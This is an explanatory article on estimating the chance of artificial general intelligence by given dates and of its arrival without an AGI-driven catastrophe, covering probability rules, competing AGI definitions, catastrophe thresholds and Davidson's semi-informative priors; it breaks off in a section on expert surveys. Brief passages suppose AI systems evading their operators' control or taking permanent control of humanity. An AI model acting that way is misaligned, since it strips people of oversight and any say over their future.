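# How likely is artificial general intelligence in the coming decades, and how likely is it without a catastrophe that it causes?

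## The two probabilities and what they refer to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. For most of computing's history, each AI program did one job, such as playing chess or reading handwritten postcodes. The large language models of the 2020s write, program, translate and answer questions in almost any field. Several of the companies that build them, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say their goal is AGI. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and what would follow. Some expect large gains in health and income, and some fear that people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or that small groups could use such systems to make engineered viruses and other weapons.

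The two questions are how likely AGI is by a given year, and how likely it is by that year without a catastrophe that it causes. Answering them, or checking someone else's answers, requires a few terms from statistics.

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened. If 60 of the last 100 large railway projects finished late, a sensible first guess for a new one, before looking at its plans, is a 60% chance of delay. Those 100 projects are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. A different reference class would give a different rate. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens, such as a railway going over budget given that it is late. A joint probability is the probability that both events happen, which is the probability of one multiplied by the conditional probability of the other. If a railway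 has a 60% chance of being late, and late railways have a 50% chance of going over budget, the chance of both is 30%.

### How the two probabilities fit together

An AGI-driven catastrophe is a catastrophe that would not have happened without AGI. Nobody can suffer one in a future where AGI does not exist. So the futures in which AGI arrives divide completely into those where it causes a catastrophe and those where it does not, and a subtraction separates them:

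P(AGI and no AGI-driven catastrophe) = P(AGI) − P(AGI-driven catastrophe)

The multiplication rule supplies the last term. The probability of an AGI-driven catastrophe equals P(AGI) × P(catastrophe given AGI), where the catastrophe is again one that AGI causes. Putting that into the first line gives a second form:

P(AGI and no AGI-driven catastrophe) = P(AGI) × (1 − P(catastrophe given AGI))

Suppose, hypothetically, that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 60 have AGI, and in 6 of those it causes a catastrophe. The probability of AGI is then 60%, and the probability of AGI without a catastrophe that it causes is 54%. The difference of 6 percentage points is the probability of an AGI-driven catastrophe.

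None of this assumes that AGI and catastrophe are independent, meaning that learning that one has happened would leave the probability of the other unchanged. They are dependent, since an AGI-driven catastrophe can't happen without AGI. A common mistake is to multiply the 60% by 94%, the overall chance of no such catastrophe, to get 56.4%. The 94% includes the 40 futures without AGI, so this calculation treats them as evidence that AGI is safe.

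The second probability means little on its own. Someone who puts AGI at 90% and the risk given AGI at 40% also gets 54%, but with a 36% chance of an AGI-driven catastrophe, six times the figure in the first example. Forecasters should give at least two of the three numbers so that readers can calculate the third.

Both probabilities also depend on the dates they cover. If AGI arrives in 2049 and causes a catastrophe in 2055, an estimate that only covers events up to 2050 would count this as AGI without catastrophe. To be consistent, one can either use the same end year for both probabilities or consider only AGI that arrives by 2050 and follow its effects for a stated period afterwards. Subtracting a catastrophe estimate for 2100 from an AGI estimate for 2050 is inconsistent, because some of the catastrophes before 2100 would come from AGI built after 2050. When both probabilities use the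 same end year, choosing a later year cannot lower the probability that AGI has arrived. It may raise or lower the probability that AGI has arrived without catastrophe, since a longer period also leaves more time for a catastrophe to happen.

### Arrival without catastrophe is not arrival without risk

Playing Russian roulette once, with one round in six chambers, is dangerous even if the player survives. Likewise, the 54 futures in the example include every one in which people took a serious gamble with AGI and avoided a catastrophe.

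The 10% could describe two different situations. Every possible AGI might carry a one-in-ten chance of disaster, or nine designs in ten might be entirely safe and the tenth certain to end badly, with nobody able to tell beforehand which is which. The overall probability is the same, but a reliable test of the design would remove the danger only in the second case, because in the first every design carries the same risk.

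A safe arrival would also be only weak evidence about who had judged the risk correctly. Suppose an observer thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If AGI arrives without causing a catastrophe, the observer should lower the probability of the 10% view from 50% to about 48%, because a safe arrival was likely under both views.

AGI could turn out badly without causing a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which participants divided their expectations among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and the next was "on balance bad". A future of lasting mass unemployment or harsher dictatorship could be "on balance bad" and still count as AGI without catastrophe.

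### What counts as AGI

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and adds that no generally accepted test exists. Forecasts usually do come with a definition, but the definitions differ greatly in how much a system must be able to do to count as AGI.

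The least demanding of those in wide use belongs to a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and the site scores them for accuracy. In its original wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* asked for a single unified system that could do four things:

- pass a conversation test of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
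- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd questions, which ask what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, having seen fewer than ten such exams in training
- learn the Atari video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms within 100 hours of play.

According to the question's text, this is "arguably" a somewhat lower bar, and a typical college-educated person could easily do all of it. The site has since retitled the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), so it is worth checking which question an old Metaculus date for "AGI" came from. A stricter Metaculus question, whose criteria the Longterm Wiki reproduces, requires a system to have general robotic abilities and to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges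 who are trying to unmask it, with images and audio allowed.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In Legg's proposed test, a system must first pass a broad suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. The search is the harder part because a single gap that ordinary people do not have would fail the system.

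Demis Hassabis, who runs the same company, uses "AGI" without a qualifier to mean something close to Legg's full version, with further requirements. At Davos in January 2026, he said it must have all human cognitive capabilities, up to the level of Einstein's physics or Mozart's music, as well as physical skill (transcribed in Marcus 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). Hassabis and Legg can therefore give different dates for "AGI" even if they agree on how fast the technology is moving.

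The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more exact definition in its repeated surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts, practised forecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panel forecasts whether more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. A cautious or divided panel could reach that agreement some time after the system appears. Panellists also name a year for the agreement, assuming it happens before 2100, so their median year is not a year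 by which they think AGI has a 50% chance.

AI Impacts uses a more demanding definition. Its survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks and excludes only aspects of work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. AI Impacts asked a separate group of participants about a second milestone, full automation of labour, which is the point when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people.

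The researchers' answers put the second milestone decades after HLMI. On a plain reading it should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task could do every occupation too. The gap shows how much a survey figure can depend on the question's wording.

The superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone, used in the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, is a forecasting group that models how AI might speed up its own development, and it has mostly replaced the word AGI with more precise terms. A superhuman AI researcher can fully automate AI research, making human researchers obsolete. Without human researchers, it must choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff whose members were all as good as the company's best researcher, using 1% of the company's computing power. It must also be able to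 do all the company's programming using 5%. Such a system could still be useless at work outside AI research, such as tax law. The project tracks this milestone because automated research might quickly produce broader abilities. It calls a system with those abilities a "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States after three months of preparation.

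| Milestone | Work it covers | Level it must reach | Cost and availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Four set tests | A typical college-educated person | A public report; no cost limit |
| Minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks most people do | A typical person | Not stated |
| LEAP's AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Above the 90th-percentile professional | On sale, at up to 5 times human cost |
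| HLMI | Every task, physical ones included | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people; need not be in use |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people; need not be in use |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research and its programming | A whole staff as good as the best researcher | A small share of one company's computing power |

The rows down to full automation of labour are ordered roughly from lenient to strict. The order isn't exact, because HLMI that a company built and kept secret would meet AI Impacts' definition but not LEAP's, which requires a product on sale. The superhuman AI researcher has no fixed place in the order, because it combines a very high standard with a very narrow field.

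If meeting one definition guarantees meeting another, the stricter milestone can't be more likely by a given date than the more lenient one, so any set of forecasts that violates this is inconsistent. The probability of AGI and the probability of catastrophe given AGI must also use the same definition of AGI. Suppose weakly general AI has a 90% chance of arriving by some date, HLMI has a 40% chance, and catastrophe given HLMI has a 10% chance. The probability that HLMI arrives by that date and causes a catastrophe is then 4%. Multiplying the 90% by the 10% to get 9% would be a mistake, because the 10% is conditional on HLMI, not on weakly general AI.

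Even the term HLMI has to be quoted with its definition, because researchers have defined it differently. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom earlier used it for machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a far lower bar than AI Impacts' requirement that machines can do every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, attaches that older definition to AI Impacts' results in one passage. It also describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, though AI Impacts asked only whether the machines could be built. Language models wrote most of the review's text and the researchers checked it, so its account of other people's definitions is best compared with the originals.

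For its HLMI question, AI Impacts also asked participants to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Their answers are therefore conditional probabilities, and a forecaster who wants the unconditional probability of HLMI has to allow for wars, pandemics and anything else that might stop the work. For example, if the chance of HLMI is 50% without disruption, and the chance of a disruption that would prevent it is 10%, the unconditional probability is 45%.

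### Capability, deployment and social transformation

In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. Capability existence is when a system first has the given ability, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment is when widely used products and workflows include that ability. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

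Computer scientists tend to forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists tend to forecast how much it will change the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

The length of the gap between the stages is uncertain. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment and shorten the gap further. Electrification is therefore better evidence that a gap can exist than of how long it will be.

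Most of the definitions in the table refer to capability. HLMI and full automation of labour do so explicitly, and the superhuman AI researcher would count even if only the company that built it ever used it. LEAP's definition also requires the system to be on sale, but businesses need not have reorganised around it. Another common target, "transformative AI", refers to the last stage and is usually defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A forecaster will normally give a later date for transformative AI than for AGI, so an estimate for one cannot be used as an estimate for the other.

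Estimates of the risk of catastrophe should start from the capability stage, because a system that can design a weapon or evade its operators' control may be dangerous before it has any customers. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to tie safety measures to capability. Labour and education policy can wait for measurable effects on the economy.

### What counts as a catastrophe

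The phrase "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition, according to the review article *Extinction of the human species* (2025), so forecasters have to set a threshold. The most widely used one comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and forecasters with strong records debated the chances of several disasters. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe was defined as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, which at today's population means over 800 million people. Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the people then alive, but over a few decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. For extinction, the tournament set a limit of 5,000 survivors, so not everybody had to die.

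*Extinction of the human species* cites Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the simpler definition of existential catastrophe as human extinction. Greaves observes that humanity will end at some time whatever anyone does, so Bostrom's definition needs the word "premature". People could also survive in large numbers but permanently lose any say over their future. AI Impacts' survey covers that possibility by asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

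Extinction is the narrowest of these outcomes. Mass death and permanent disempowerment overlap without either one including the other.

| Outcome | More than 10% dead within five years | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills 15% of humanity in two years and societies recover | Yes | No |
| Everyone dies within a year | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take permanent control and few people die | No | Yes |
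| Wars kill 15% of humanity, spread evenly over 40 years, and societies recover | No | No |

Adding the two risks together counts their overlap twice. In the earlier example, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2050. Suppose AGI-driven mass death has a probability of 5%, AGI-driven existential catastrophe 4%, and an event that is both 3%. The probability of at least one is then 5 + 4 − 3, or 6%. AGI without mass death has a probability of 55%, AGI without existential catastrophe 56%, and AGI without either 54%. If disempowerment made up a larger share of the risk, these figures would be further apart, and a forecaster who counted only deaths would miss most of the danger.

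To count as AGI-driven, a catastrophe must also happen after AGI exists and because of it. If terrorists use AGI to design a virus that they could not have made otherwise, the deaths count, even though people chose to release it. Deaths from a virus that they would have made anyway do not count. A war that one state starts to stop a rival from building AGI does not count either, if it breaks out before anyone has succeeded. Fear of AGI may have caused that war, but including it would put AGI-driven catastrophes into futures without AGI, and the subtraction would no longer work.

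AI Impacts' extinction question asks about "future AI advances" of any sort and does not tell participants to assume that HLMI arrives. An answer is therefore an overall probability, which has to be converted to get the risk given AGI. If a researcher answers 6% and thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within the same period, the implied risk given AGI is 10%, provided that none of the danger the researcher has in mind comes from weaker systems.

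## Finding a base rate for something that has never happened

A forecaster can find a base rate for railway delays or pandemics by counting past cases, but there are no past cases of AGI. Dividing the number of successes by the number of years of trying gives zero, which can't be right, because the same calculation would have given every invention a zero chance the day before it was made. The forecaster needs another way to choose a prior, meaning a probability to hold before looking at the detailed evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

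### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined somebody who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise. He started by assuming that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely, then adjusted for each sunrise. The resulting probability of a sunrise tomorrow is (N + 1) / (N + 2). Simple counting would give the same answer if there had been two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

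Most accounts date the start of AI research to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. If each year from 1957 to 2026 counts as a trial, and 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures and no successes. Laplace's rule then puts the chance that AGI arrives in 2027 at 1/72, and the chance that it arrives by the end of 2050 at about 25%.

That figure depends on an absurd starting point. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) points out that the researchers at Dartmouth would have had to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and anyone in 1956 could have known that. Seventy years of failure have lowered the rule's estimate, but it is still too high.

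The rule also gives different probabilities for different lengths of trial, even when nothing about AI research changes. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the probability of AGI in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%. If it lasts a month, the probability rises to 99%.

Davidson makes the same complaint about everyday uses of the rule. Somebody who applied it to a month-old building would guess that it will stand for about another month, although most buildings last far longer. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a page on a personal wiki, replies that this is unfair because the critic is using knowledge of other buildings. A person who had never seen a building could do no better than the rule. That is a reasonable defence of the rule, but it doesn't justify the estimate for AGI, because forecasters have seen many other research projects and have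 no reason to ignore them.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can together match the best people at almost every kind of mental work without costing more than they would. This definition excludes physical work, which AI Impacts includes in HLMI.

He asks what a person should believe who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a yearly note. The note gives the number of AI researchers, the amount of computing power in use, and whether AGI exists yet. It doesn't mention chess programs or chatbots. To turn this into a probability, Davidson generalises Laplace's rule so that it has four adjustable inputs:

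- the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the very first trial succeeds
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures lower that chance
- the start of the research period, before which the absence of AGI tells a forecaster very little
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year or a given increase in computing power.

Laplace's rule is the special case with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/2. A virtual success is a success in an imaginary trial added to the real observations. For example, one virtual success in 300 imaginary trials gives a first-trial probability of 1/300.

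If p is the first-trial probability and v is the number of virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1 / (1/p + n/v). Suppose p is 1/100 and a century of yearly trials has failed. The estimate for the next year is then 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the last two estimates unreasonable. If the yearly chance really were 1/100, a century of failure would have a probability of about 37%, which is surprising enough to justify lowering the estimate somewhat, but not by a factor of eleven. He prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and mostly uses 1.

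Using one virtual success makes p, the first-trial probability, easy to interpret. If p is 1/300, there is an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years of trying.

The start date of the research period matters less than one might expect. Even if the count begins in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, ancient years deserve much less weight than modern ones because technology advanced far more slowly then. Weighting every year equally would lower the probability of AGI between 2021 and 2036 to about 0.2%. When Davidson instead weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern years, and an estimate of 4.2% drops only to about 3%. Starting the count around 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to one estimate of the human brain's,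 removes 44 years of failures, which raises high estimates noticeably and low ones very little.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

The most important input is also the hardest to estimate. Davidson looks for limits on it in four reference classes, counting each calendar year as one trial.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability it suggests | Davidson's view of its relevance |
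|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About ten such efforts, of which fewer than half of one should succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
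| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history, with more weight on periods of fast technological progress | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | A yearly chance of solution of about 1/170, from AI Impacts' data | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The reference class with the best data is the least like AGI, and the class most like AGI consists of successes, so it provides little evidence of how many comparable projects failed. Davidson tries to correct for this with a conservative reading, which amounts to a 25% chance that a serious field achieves such a goal within 100 years.

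He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and says that someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. The range is a judgement informed by historical examples, and other researchers have no data set from which to recalculate it.

### A worked base rate for 2027 to 2050

With one virtual success, the arithmetic reduces to a single formula. Let b stand for 1/p − 1. After n failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (b + n) / (b + n + 1). The chance that the one after it fails as well is (b + n + 1) / (b + n + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, each denominator cancels the next numerator, and only (b + n) / (b + n + m) remains as the chance that all of the next m trials fail. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

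P(AGI in the next m trials) = m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

Davidson counted 64 failures up to 2020 and 16 more trials to the end of 2036. With those numbers, the formula gives 8.9% for a first-trial probability of 1/100, 4.2% for 1/300 and 1.5% for 1/1000, which match his results. For the period from 2027 to 2050, there are 70 failures and 24 trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 24 / (299 + 70 + 24), or about 6%.

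| First-trial probability | Chance in 2027, after 70 failures | AGI from 2027 to 2050 | The same, if AGI had a 20% chance of being impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 25% | 1% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 12% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 6% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 2% | 2% |

Davidson's preferred range therefore gives between 2% and 12%. Laplace's 25% is close to the highest figure the formula can give, not a neutral one in the middle. Even if the first trial had been almost certain to succeed, the result could not exceed 24/94, or just under 26%.

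The second column shows that decades of failure barely change the estimate of someone who always thought AGI would be hard, though they should greatly lower the estimate of anyone who thought it would be easy. A person who started at 1/1000 has moved only to 1/1070. The 70 years of failed attempts are therefore a poor argument for a very low probability. Davidson calculates that an estimate much below 5% for 2036 would have to come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

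The last column allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gave this a 20% chance and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. Seventy years of failure were certain if AGI is impossible, but had only a 1-in-71 chance under the rule. By the end of 2026 the forecaster should therefore be about 95% sure that AGI is impossible, and give it only about a 1% chance of arriving by 2050. A forecaster who also gave impossibility a 20% chance, but started with a first-trial probability of 1/100, would find the failures much less surprising and should still give AGI a 9% chance by 2050. Davidson considers such extreme swings, in which the forecaster who was more optimistic in 1956 ends up far more pessimistic, a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

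### Counting researchers and computing power instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because only a handful of people worked on AI in 1957 and many thousands do now. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation with two other definitions of a trial.

In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI requires. It could take ten or a thousand times the work done so far, so each 1% increase should get a similar chance of success. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, every calendar year contains the same number of trials.

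Converting from calendar years requires a typical growth rate. Davidson uses 4.3% a year, the average growth of the American research workforce between 1930 and 2014. For AI he uses 11%, because the number of peer-reviewed papers in the field had grown by about that much each year for two decades. One year of AI research then counts for roughly two and a half years in a typical field. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raises the estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. It also raises the estimate for 2027 to 2050 from 6% to about 11%, if the growth continues until 2050. However, estimates of the growth of AI research range from 3% to 21% a year.

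If research effort grows at a steady rate, this estimate for 2050 stays below 26%, however fast that rate is. Faster steady growth means more trials to come, but also more past trials that failed. The estimate can exceed 26% only if growth accelerates, so that each coming year contains more trials than past years did.

In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This fits the view that bigger training runs drive progress. Davidson estimates that about five doublings of computing power are equivalent to one doubling of research. He bases this on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. On his figures, each tenfold increase in the largest training run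 counts for about 11 years of work in a typical field.

Davidson then had to forecast how much computation the largest training runs would use. The largest as of 2020 had trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3, at a cost of about $4.6 million. He assumed that computation would become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and that the most expensive run would by then cost either $100 million or $100 billion. The 16 years to 2036 would contain about 36 years' worth of trials in the first case and about 69 in the second. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2036 is 7% in the first case and 13% in the second.

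Repeating this calculation in 2026 means counting the growth in computing power since 2020 as past rather than future. Computing power that companies have already used without producing AGI counts as failed trials. Only future growth raises the estimate, so the increase since GPT-3 is not a reason for a higher prior unless it suggests that more growth will follow.

Davidson also uses biology to set the odds for computing power a second way. He starts from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30. A colleague's estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history is 10^41. Davidson gets a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 if he assumes even odds of AGI by the time a training run matches the 30-year figure, and 17% if he assumes even odds by the time one matches the evolutionary figure.

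The far larger requirement produces the higher probability because the evolutionary calculation counts fewer failures. It ignores all training runs below 10^21 operations, about two weeks of brain activity, because they had no chance of producing AGI. GPT-3 was only about 300 times larger than that, so by 2020 there had been few failures to count. The lifetime calculation counts failures from 1956. Davidson says he doesn't literally believe any of these biological assumptions, but they raise his central estimate based on computing power from about 10% to 15%.

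| Definition of a trial | AGI by 2036, cautious inputs | Central inputs | High inputs | High inputs, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

### The combined estimate

Davidson uses intuition to set the initial weights for his overall figure, giving 30% to each definition of a trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts the weights for the failures up to 2020, which reduces the weight of versions of the model that made AGI likely by then.

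The result is an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cautious choices for all the inputs give 1% and 5%, and aggressive choices give 18% and 35%. The central estimate rises by only 12 percentage points in the 64 years after 2036 because Davidson assumes that by then spending on the largest training run has stopped rising and the number of AI researchers is growing by about 4% a year. Each failed trial also lowers the estimated chance that the next one will succeed.

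Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains the report in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) and gives approximate values for other years. The probability of AGI reaches 10% in about 2044 and 11% by 2050, and does not reach 50% until after 2100. The article mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. His value is 1/300, or about 0.3%, and 4% is his result for 2036 with yearly trials. Using 4% in the formula would give 15% for 2036, almost four times his result.

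The 8% is also out of date. It allows for AGI in any year from 2021, although Davidson thought the systems of the time might rule it out for the next five years. He therefore calculated what the estimate would be if 2025 ended without AGI, and it fell to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remained. On his definition of AGI, 4.6% is now the better figure to quote from the report, because the 8% includes years that have already passed.

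### Objections and replies

Davidson says he picked his four reference classes because he could get numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant. His reviewers suggested others, including very hard goals that people have had since ancient times, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. A forecaster who put AGI in that group would choose a much lower first-trial probability.

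A related worry is that the method would give a sizable probability to almost anything, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different. No serious scientific field is looking for the stone, centuries of searching failed, and it may well be impossible. AGI has thousands of researchers working towards it, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. These differences are a good reason to exclude the least promising comparisons, but they don't settle which value between 1/1000 and 1/100 is right, and that choice alone changes the estimate for 2050 by a factor of six.

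The reference classes are also too vague to distinguish one definition of AGI from another. "An ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build" describes LEAP's AGI and AI Impacts' HLMI equally well, though HLMI is much harder to achieve. Davidson accepts that small changes to the definition would probably not alter his judgements. A prior of 6% therefore can't support a claim that one milestone will come before another.

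The mathematics assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. The estimate falls over time only because each failure is evidence that the chance was low all along. But AGI had almost no chance of arriving in 1957, because researchers had not yet developed the ideas and machines that later work would build on.

Davidson tests this by supposing that researchers must complete several independent parts to build AGI. He keeps the chance of success within the first 100 years at 25%, as before. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 4.2% with one part, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. The estimate rises because requiring more parts lowers the chance of success in the early decades, so the chance in later decades must be higher to keep the 100-year total at 25%. If researchers must complete the parts in order, the yearly chance after about 50 years is again within a factor of two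 of the simple model's.

These results depend on not knowing how many parts are left. Suppose a forecaster is sure that three independent parts remain, and that researchers have failed at each of them since 1956. Even under Laplace's generous rule, each has only a 20% chance of completion by 2036, and the chance of all three is 0.8%. But independence is a severe assumption. It implies that solving 997 problems out of 1,000 would give no reason to expect the last three to be easier. If one method keeps improving performance on many tasks at once, as the training of large language models has done, the remaining problems are probably not independent. Much of the disagreement about AGI is about whether they are independent, and the prior can't resolve it.

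Davidson also argues that the model can be understood without the idea of trials, as a way of spreading probability over the total time, research or computing power that AGI might require. He expects that any other reasonable spread would change the result for 2036 by less than a factor of two, but he admits that his argument for this is not conclusive.

Another objection is that research doesn't simply succeed or fail. A year in which AI systems improve enormously counts as a failure, just like a year in which nothing happens. AGI may also arrive gradually, with systems meeting the lenient definitions years before the strict ones. Davidson has a convincing answer to the technical part of this objection. Dividing the research into smaller steps doesn't change the results, as long as the first-trial probability shrinks to match. His own calculations use increases of 0.01%, not 1%.

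He replies to the rest of the objection that he left out progress on purpose, because the prior is only a starting point. He also says the method is not worth using when there is an announced date, as with the release of the next iPhone once Apple has set one, or a trend steady enough to extend, as with the number of transistors on a chip. If forecasters could measure how far AI has come and how fast it is moving, they could extend that trend to predict when AGI will arrive.

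### Using the prior in 2026

There is far more direct evidence about AI in 2026 than there was in 2021, so few people should treat the 6% prior as their final answer for 2050. It is still useful for working out how strong that evidence has to be to justify a different estimate.

A probability of 6% means odds of about 15 to 1 against, so moving to 50% requires evidence that is 15 times as likely to appear in a world that gets AGI by 2050 as in a world that does not. Starting from 12%, the required factor is only 7, and starting from 2%, it is about 45. It is fair to ask anyone who gives AGI an even chance by 2050 what evidence justifies the increase. A single impressive test result probably can't, because AI systems have passed impressive tests before without being close to AGI. Several separate pieces of evidence might, since three that are each two and a half times as likely in a world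 with AGI by 2050 combine to a factor of about 15.

Multiplying like this works only if the prior and the evidence used to update it are separate. A forecaster who chooses the higher prior based on computing power, then raises it again because a trend in computing power points to an early date, has counted some of the same growth twice. The prior based on calendar years avoids this problem, so it is usually safer to combine with a projection of current trends.

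Under this prior, the estimate should change very little just because time passes. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, another year without AGI lowers the estimated chance for the following year from 1/370 to 1/371. If someone's expected date for AGI moves by several years within a few months, new evidence or a new reading of the old evidence must have caused the change.

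## What surveys and forecasting panels say about arrival

Forecasts by people who work on AI or follow it closely already take account of much of the evidence that a base rate leaves out, but they differ by decades. In autumn 2026, two leaders of Google DeepMind expected AGI before 2030. A panel of experts had given 2050 a few months earlier, and answers to one question in the longest-running survey of AI researchers had produced 2098. To compare these dates, a reader needs to know whom the organisers asked, how they worded the question, and how they combined the answers into a single year.

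### Whom AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For each survey, it writes to every author it can reach who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. The first two rounds covered two conferences, and those since 2023 have covered five conferences and a journal.

The most recent results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Researchers answered the questions in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

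Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 round of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) took part. A reader commenting on the paper raised the concern that those who answered might differ from those who did not. Researchers who see little danger in AI, for example, may never have opened the survey, and they might have answered differently.

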